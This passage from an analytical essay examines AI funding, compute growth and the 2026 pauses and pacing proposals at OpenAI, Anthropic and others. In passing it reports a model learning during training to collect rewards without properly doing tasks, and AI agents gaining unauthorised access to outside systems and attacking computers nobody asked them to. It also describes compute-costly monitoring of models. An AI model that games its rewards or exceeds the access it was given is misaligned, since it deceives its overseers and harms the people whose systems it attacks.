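The revenue gap is partly due to accounting. Dina explains that Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI excludes the partner's cut on some of these deals. The adjusted results exclude share-based pay, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including such costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

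OpenAI's revenue covered about 48% of its adjusted operating costs, and the rest had to come from investors, lenders or money it had already raised. This is only a rough guide to its cash needs, because an operating loss can differ a lot from net cash spent. But if OpenAI suddenly had to cover its costs from revenue alone, it would need to cut them by about half. Most of the cuts would probably fall on research, because serving paying customers brings in the revenue.

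For now OpenAI can raise money on easy terms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock-market listing until 2027. At that valuation, selling 3.5% of the company would pay for a year of losses at the third-quarter rate. If the valuation fell by four fifths, OpenAI would have to sell 17% to raise the same sum, and existing shareholders might well prefer a smaller research budget.

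Anthropic needs new capital mainly to pay for future compute. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That covers 16% of the commitments, so revenue or new capital has to pay for at least the other 84%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in likely compute payments outside that total. How much new capital Anthropic needs depends on sales growth, which has slowed since the second quarter, when revenue rose 144%. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would be $68 billion a year. If the commitments were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost nearly $90 billion a year, before salaries and other expenses.

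A funding crisis at the developers would spread to the companies that build computing capacity for them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These companies have other profitable businesses, so they could keep building for a while if AI investors lost interest. But OpenAI and Anthropic are among their largest compute customers, and they would be unlikely to keep adding capacity for customers that could not pay.

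### What higher interest rates did

Between March 2022 and July 2023, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5%. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and distant profits less valuable, which should hurt an industry that loses money now in the hope of large profits later. Overall investment in start-ups fell steeply.

AI spending grew instead, as the sevenfold rise in Nvidia's H100 sales during 2023 shows. If higher interest rates slowed AI funding, something much stronger outweighed that effect, most obviously the success of ChatGPT, which was released eight months after the first rate increase. Because the two events came so close together, it is impossible to tell how much faster spending would have grown if rates had stayed low.

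The small effect is not surprising. A rise of five percentage points in interest rates adds $500 million a year to the cost of borrowing $10 billion. That can make a warehouse project with a 7% return unprofitable, but it matters little to an investor who expects a stake in an AI company to triple. The largest buyers could also pay for chips out of existing profits. Rates could matter more in future if data centres rely more on borrowed money or if investors start expecting ordinary returns.

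### If spending stopped growing

If a leading developer kept its annual compute spending flat, its compute would grow only because each dollar bought more. The growth rate of training compute before 2010 can serve as a proxy for that improvement, because budgets per system were roughly flat then. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months in that period, which means it grew 1.48-fold a year.

Recent spending gives a rough check on the assumed rate of 1.48. The four big technology companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, a 1.7-fold increase per year. Multiplying that by 1.48 gives 2.5-fold, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for growth in the computing power of chips sold. The match is partly luck, because capital spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, but it suggests that the assumed rate is roughly right.

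OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, or two doublings. With flat spending, it would grow by 0.56 doublings a year, which is 72% slower. In the growth model of Whitfill and colleagues, growth in the time horizon slows by the same proportion. The table starts from the late 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months and uses the interval from Sevilla and colleagues to vary the assumption.

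| Compute per dollar doubles every | Compute growth per year | Fall in growth rate | New doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.0 months | 1.63 times | 65% | 10 months |
| 21.3 months | 1.48 times | 72% | 13 months |
| 29.3 months | 1.33 times | 80% | 18 months |

In the middle case, going from 12-hour tasks to month-long ones would take about four years instead of 14 months. This is a much sharper slowdown than the one in OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its compute budget still grows.

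The model ties all improvement in methods to compute, so these figures are probably close to an upper limit. If methods kept making training three times as efficient every year, however little compute grew, effective compute would grow 4.4-fold a year instead of 12-fold. The growth rate would fall by 40%, and the time horizon would double every six months. AI systems that do research could move the outcome toward this milder case.

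The slowdown would also be gradual for a company that buys its chips and keeps them. If its purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year, its total stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. A company that rents chips would notice the slowdown sooner, and rental prices do not always follow the cost of making chips. Spending would have to fall by about a third every year to stop yearly purchases of computing power from growing.

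### Did the money or the results fail first?

Funding is arguably the strongest lever on the pace of AI development on record. ARPA's money turned American AI from a few small projects into a large field in the 1960s, and corporate budgets broke the old compute trend in 2015. One objection is that the AI winters followed disappointing results, so slow progress caused the funding cuts rather than the reverse.

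The order of events in the 1980s suggests that disappointing results led to the funding cuts, rather than the reverse. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of a coming "AI Winter" in 1984, when funding was still plentiful, because he thought expectations were far too high. Customers then found expert systems hard to maintain, cheaper workstations displaced Lisp machines, and military contractors missed their targets. The larger cuts came after these problems. Funding didn't guarantee results either. Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as logical rules, had generous industrial backing from 1983 and survived the winter, but it never became the system its founder had planned.

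The cuts of the 1970s are better evidence because politics caused some of them. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment amid anger over the Vietnam War and the military's influence on universities. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and Haigh writes that its aim was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's AI laboratory in Edinburgh. DARPA's speech programme ended in a dispute about testing, even though one of its systems had arguably met the original goals.

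Those cuts badly damaged British AI and American robotics, while the field kept growing. Funding cuts, like export controls, could set back a laboratory or a country without visibly slowing everyone else. But the evidence of growth is mostly a count of people. Nobody had a measure of capability like the time horizon, so a slowdown in progress could have gone unrecorded.

Neither winter is a good test of what a funding cut would do now. In the 1980s, extra money bought more hand-written rules and specialised machines, and neither led to steadily better systems. Today it buys compute, which raises capability fairly predictably, so a cut should slow progress more than it did then. Results also still affect funding. A run of weak models would lower developers' valuations and leave them less to spend on compute for the next models. Universities might not make up the shortfall, because AI busts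 have reduced research funding along with commercial investment, as Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research*.

Funding has also become harder for any one person to control. In the 1970s a few officials could end a programme, because AI had few sponsors and almost nothing to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in about $27 billion a quarter from customers, and investors in many countries want to buy their shares. Epoch AI expects that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could still disrupt the Gulf states' investment in AI and slow data centre construction, but probably not derail it.

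## When a single company slows its own work

A company can slow down by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so several times in 2026, mostly after AI models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The pauses were short, and outsiders can't easily tell how much they delayed progress.

### Four ways to slow down

A company can withhold a finished model from the public, limit how its own staff use the model, pause a training run, or move staff from capability research to safety work. Journalists often call all of these a pause, but withholding a release does not directly slow development, since the company can still build on the model. It may even have more chips for research, because it is not using them to serve customers. Withholding a release can still slow development indirectly, because the company gives up revenue that could have bought compute and rivals can't distil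 a model they can't access.

The other three measures each reduce an input to developing the next model. Pausing a training run reduces compute, moving researchers reduces human labour, and limiting internal use reduces the labour of AI agents, which now contributes substantially.

Moving staff to safety work probably delays a company the least. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' growth model that gives labour two thirds of the weight, moving a tenth of a company's capability researchers for three months slows research by about 7%, so the company loses about six days of progress in its methods. If it halted all research for the same period, it would lose the full three months.

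### Withheld models before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs. It published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy. OpenAI continued its research during this time, and in May 2020 it described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

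Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude went on sale the following March. If Anthropic had released a good chatbot first, the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT might have begun some months earlier. This is speculative, but delaying that investment is the most plausible way a withheld model could have slowed the whole field.

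OpenAI spent about seven months on testing and further work between training GPT-4 and releasing it in March 2023. Charts that date GPT-4 by its release therefore show the frontier reaching that level about seven months later than it did.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic slowed parts of its work well before the summer's incidents. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had learned during reinforcement learning to collect rewards without properly doing its tasks. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. In April, the company froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, for about a month. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them. They flagged more than 10% as faulty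 and put those back only after fixing them.

Also in April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Moving product engineers delays new features more than new models, so the researchers' move matters more for the pace of AI. However, Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved.

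OpenAI first responded to its July incident by limiting internal use of its frontier models. It stopped running them in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored code execution in a more restricted form. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause any internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

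OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. On that date, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, calls this a pause in frontier training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says more precisely that only some aspects of training stopped, since smaller runs and evaluations continued.

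Anthropic's summer pause was also partial. The company stopped using the riskier reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and had resumed most reinforcement learning by 31 August. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

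On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, in pretraining the company's next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its trained parameters from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

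| When in 2026 | Company | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | changes to reinforcement-learning environments | about a month |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | work of about 150 product engineers and some researchers | until each team met set conditions |
| Summer | OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its newest models | two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | still on hold on 18 August |
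| August | Anthropic | riskier reinforcement-learning environments | several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From November | Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks |

Amodei also announced an experimental limit on internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. For now, this delays the research only slightly. If the new model would make that research 20% faster than the old model does, researchers using the old model for 14 days finish what would have taken just under 12 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. The loss can never exceed 14 days per model.

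The wait would have a larger effect if models began improving their successors very quickly. A generation that took two weeks to build would take four with the wait, and a company that used each model to build the next could complete at most 26 generations a year, however quickly it built them. Lotz reports that Amodei calls the wait a small first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. However, Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier, and its staff can keep using older models during the wait.

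### What the companies gave up

OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total in days or dollars. It does say that monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's actions and internal activity for signs of trouble, adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers.

That permanent overhead could easily delay research more than the two-week pause. If all research compute went to monitored work, OpenAI would need 1.2 times as many chips to do the same research. Its compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so it would take about seven weeks to add that much, and monitoring would cause a one-time delay of the same length. In practice, monitoring covers only part of the compute, so the delay is shorter, but it would still reach two weeks if a little over a quarter of research compute went to monitored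 work.

The delay from Anthropic's April freeze is harder to estimate, because some of the work also helped capability. A model learns little of value from a task that is broken or that it can cheat on, so fixing the faulty environments may have made later training more effective and recovered some of the lost month.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports two of Amodei's examples: holding Mythos back for four months and turning away companies controlled by China. These decisions hurt Anthropic's business but did not directly slow its research.

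Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the November delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much. They may have expected it to lose a little time but gain more in trust from customers and governments. However, a share price reflects expected profit, and a delay can slow the growth of capability without reducing profit.

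### Whether the pauses show up in the data

OpenAI released Astra to the public later in 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. The August restrictions probably delayed the release, but OpenAI's account of them doesn't include an original release date.

Capability scores are too imprecise to settle the question. At the rates of progress seen in 2025 and 2026, six weeks of progress adds about 1.2 to 2.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and an update to the index can change a model's score by a similar amount. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a complete six-week halt would leave it 23% shorter than otherwise, which is also well within the uncertainty for recent models.

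Anthropic sped up despite its earlier measures. METR found that the company has accelerated since October 2025, a period that includes the April freeze, the staff moves and the August pause, though it might have sped up more without them.

The August pauses don't clearly show whether pausing made either company lose ground to its rivals. They come close to being natural experiments, because the incidents largely determined their timing. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other. Even a clear change in the gap between them would be ambiguous, because one may have had a better model nearly ready.

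Public models also give an incomplete picture of who is ahead. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A rival that matched Mythos 5 could think it had caught up with Anthropic when it was still behind.

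Outsiders usually learned of the pauses late. Anthropic described its April freeze at the end of August, and OpenAI described its two-week pause after completing it. METR agreed to review the incidents at both companies, but a review of what went wrong does not establish how many chips stood idle or were switched to other work. Evaluators working inside a company with employee-level access could check that, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

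### The length of the pause and the size of the lead

A simple model shows how much one company's pause can delay the frontier. Assume that all companies advance at the same speed, that a pause stops a company completely, and that it resumes at its old speed. If the leader pauses, the frontier stops until either the leader resumes or the next company catches up. So

delay to the frontier = the shorter of the leader's pause and its lead

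If a follower pauses, the frontier is not delayed at all, because the leader carries on.

If a company that leads by one month pauses for six weeks, the next company catches up after a month and starts to advance the frontier again. The frontier ends up a month behind where it would have been, and the former leader resumes about two weeks behind its rival. If the lead is three months, the same pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks, and the leader is still about seven weeks ahead when it resumes.

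A more general version covers pauses by several companies. Suppose a company starts *g* behind the leader and pauses for *p*. It would reach the leader's starting position after *g* + *p*, so the frontier is delayed by the smallest *g* + *p* among all the companies. This gives the last row of the table, in which the rival copies the pause.

| Who pauses for six weeks | Leader's lead | Delay to the frontier | Position afterwards |
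|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | one month | one month | former leader about two weeks behind |
| Leader only | three months | six weeks | leader about seven weeks ahead |
| Follower only | one month | none | follower about ten weeks behind |
| Both | one month | six weeks | leader still one month ahead |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause is substantial for the company because it could use up its whole lead. But a short lead also makes the pause less useful for slowing everyone else. If Anthropic was a month ahead, the last two weeks of its pause did not slow the frontier, and if it was behind, none of the pause did.

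A pause can therefore be far more effective if other companies copy it. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to the situation in the last row by accident, because they had similar problems at the same time. That would have delayed the frontier only if no third company was close behind, and only to the extent that the paused work limited progress.

The model is weakest on partial pauses. Anthropic delayed pretraining, but its researchers could still improve existing AI models with reinforcement learning and run experiments for later ones. The six-week delay might have set the company back by nearly six weeks if pretraining was going to limit its progress that winter, but by much less if it had plenty of other useful work for the same chips.

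The model also assumes that rivals progress at the same speed whatever the leader does. They may speed up if the pause brings them customers, staff or investors who hope to back a new leader. They would then catch up sooner, and the pause would delay the frontier by less than the model predicts. But a follower that depends on distilling the leader's AI models or copying its ideas could slow down once it caught up. In that case, a pause longer than the lead would delay the frontier by more than the lead.

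### Whether one company should pause

Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether would be "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. But he also wants the field to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a similar view on acting alone. He says in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

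The usual argument against a company stopping alone is that a less careful one would take its place. RogerDearnaley illustrates this with hypothetical numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads, but only 60% if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, unless it had a good chance of making the others stop too.

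How good a chance depends on the assumptions. Suppose development has a 95% chance of going well if everyone stops until it is safer to continue, and call *q* the chance that one company's stop would bring that about. Stopping beats continuing if

95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80

which requires *q* to be above 57%. If rivals would do nearly as well as Anthropic, with a 75% chance instead of 60%, then *q* only has to exceed 25%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to how much safer the company really is than its competitors.

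Supporters of a unilateral stop tend to think it matters little whether the leading company is a careful one. They argue that if a sufficiently capable AI can work out how to keep AI under control, any leader would use it for that, because no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If the problem is much harder, even a careful leader would fail. They also think that governments and rivals would find it hard to ignore a leading company that stopped at great cost to itself. Opponents reply that a company can send this signal only once, and that the signal would lose much of its force if the company resumed work a few months later having achieved little.

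The argument about a careless successor is much weaker against a short pause. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead when it resumes. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* interprets Anthropic's safety policy as requiring the company, if it finds a serious danger, to delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk or until it has used up its lead.

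The essay describes a hypothetical emergency in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and each day of delay takes perhaps $2 billion off its valuation, or about $120 billion if the delay used up the whole lead. Under such pressure, the essay predicts, the company would try the cheapest fixes first. The rise in Anthropic's shares in November doesn't refute this, because a planned six-week delay alarms investors much less than an open-ended halt over a danger the company can't fix.

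Critics of the pauses mostly object that they are too small. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that both companies slowed some work but "neither is stopping", and that Anthropic had earlier seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the pauses, arguing that Anthropic tries to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also gives them a reason to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. If years of competing at the front have sped up frontier development by several months, a six-week delay reverses only part of that.

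Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Nolan wrote in September that the two firms seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2019, when some researchers thought calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release was good advertising. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly.

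An employee could expose a false claim about dates, but might have trouble proving that Anthropic's motive for a real gap in the schedule was different from the one it gave. The six-week delay looks much the same from outside whether Anthropic made a sacrifice or relabeled a convenient break. Its decision in January would be better evidence if the new model's security or alignment still fell short and a rival was about to overtake the company. Extending the delay then would be a sacrifice, and hard to explain as publicity.

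## Attempts to slow down together

If every leading company pauses for six weeks, none loses its place and frontier development is delayed by the full six weeks. A joint slowdown is therefore more effective than a pause by one company, but each company has reasons to stay out or cheat.

### Why each company would rather race

The table shows one company's payoffs in an invented contest with a single rival that faces the same choice. Higher numbers are better for the company.

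| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather slow down together (3 each) than race each other (2 each). But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other slows down, racing gets it 4 instead of 3, and if the other races, racing gets it 2 instead of 0. So both race and get 2 each.

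A fine for racing can change the outcome. A fine of 1.5 points lowers the bottom row to 2.5 and 0.5, so a company now prefers to do whatever it expects its rival to do. With a fine above 2 points, slowing is better whatever the rival does. Shared fear that racing could end in disaster has a similar effect, because it also lowers the values in the bottom row. A large lead raises the 0 in the top row for the leader, which can slow for a while and still be ahead, but it gives the follower no reason to slow.

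Verification matters because companies face this choice again every month. Suppose both slow down, and each will resume racing if it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats gains 1 point a month until its rival finds out, then loses 1 point a month for the rest of the agreement. In a six-month pause, cheating from the first day benefits a company only if it stays hidden for more than three months. If detection takes one month, cheating is worthwhile only in the last two months, so a fixed end date weakens an agreement. The gain from cheating could be much larger than in this example if a few months' lead in automated research is enough to keep rivals from ever catching up.

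### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public, verifiable and inclusive of all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

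No major developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, Musk launched xAI in July, and Nvidia's H100 sales kept climbing. Nothing suggests that the letter changed OpenAI's schedule either, and Altman criticised it. He did say in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. No rival released a clearly better model than GPT-4 that year, so the letter could seem to have worked if judged only by new models.

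In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models would make the extra time from a pause useful.

### The calls of summer 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company saw arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The best-known of these, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let each side carry out inspections and permanently monitor one of the other's missile factories. It lasted until 2019,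 when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile.

Employees of frontier companies followed in July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and leading scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

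John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge could matter a great deal if companies are willing to slow down but doubt that others are. But the statement did not commit anyone to change a training run. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer were mostly responses to security incidents.

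### 12 September

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and any promise to slow down.
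2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

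*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how Amodei's rivals responded to his essay over nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Three months earlier, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that Musk "would never slow down". Musk's post makes that prediction less certain, but endorsing a slowdown is far easier than carrying one out.

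The executives had not agreed on what slowing meant. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman said progress would still be rapid but slower than it could be, because safety measures have significant costs. By that definition, OpenAI's extra spending on monitoring already counts as slowing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

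Some practices did change. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's second training pause began eight days after the endorsements, and *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman called for global standards during the pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own dates and conditions for pausing, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

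Spending showed no sign of a joint slowdown, as the big technology companies' investment was still growing fast. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Research could still have slowed, because a company can use new chips to serve customers or study safety, but the spending left the companies able to speed up again.

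Talks about a common limit continued. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, in October Altman told OpenAI staff about three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later plan to limit how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds, the first of which OpenAI left undefined. OpenAI also decided to publish the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a step towards a shared metric.

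### The antitrust suit

Six days after the endorsements, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs cite the September endorsements and the July statement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

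A suit like this lowers the payoff of 3 that companies get in the table from slowing together, because plaintiffs who win a private antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Amodei had anticipated the problem and wanted the government to enable talks between companies. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both positions are reasonable, because sharing a method for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay their release.

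The suit is not evidence that the companies slowed down. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies actually had an agreement, and three executives' public praise for a rival's essay is weak proof of one. If the court orders the companies to hand over internal messages, those messages could reveal more about any coordination than the companies' public statements have.

### The White House accord and the hotline

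On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

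- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor checks it too.
- A committee of the company's board oversees the whole system and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and none of the four layers limits training compute or the speed of research. Zuckerberg could sign it while opposing a coordinated slowdown. Outside auditors could eventually help verify a limit, if the companies agreed on one and let them see the relevant records.

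The companies' other business continued as usual. OpenAI launched a range of products the same day and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety.

A few days earlier, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise another exchange in or by November. Officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

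A hotline could help if an AI agent that escaped from an American company attacked Chinese computers and Beijing suspected the attack was deliberate. Neither country would learn from it what the other was training. The agreement set no limit on training or spending, and in November the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to computing power.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

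In the second part of his essay, Amodei still rejects a full pause, but thinks companies can slow down enough to keep AI safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations on an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

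Amodei and Lifland differ most on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei says a slowdown by American companies alone must not exceed their lead over China, so it can't provide that much time.

If American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese ones kept their old pace, a lead of seven months, the average since 2023, would last 14 months. The frontier would then be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. At three-quarters speed the lead would last 28 months, but the final delay would still be seven months. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a 12-month lead only just reaches the lower end of his "year or two", so by his own figures, his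 plan seems to need either Chinese cooperation or measures that slow China too. A slower frontier would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat, since they learn from American models.

The AI Futures Project has also modelled some of the measures that Anthropic has taken or proposed. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capability research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it remained in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These are median forecasts from a model with wide uncertainty, but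 they suggest that restricting AI's use in research could slow AI development much more than delaying one training run.

An international agreement would be hard to verify. Proposals generally rely on tracking AI chips and limiting what countries can train on them. Inspectors can count the chips in a known data centre, but they would find it harder to tell whether those chips are training a new model, serving customers or running research agents. Close inspection could also expose trade secrets. Supporters of a long halt accept that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and America's technological lead, and would hurt financial markets.

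Amodei suggests starting with easier agreements, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The first would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would come next, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast". That is plausible if both sides slow down, but a country that secretly kept going at full speed could gain a great deal.

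### Who would gain

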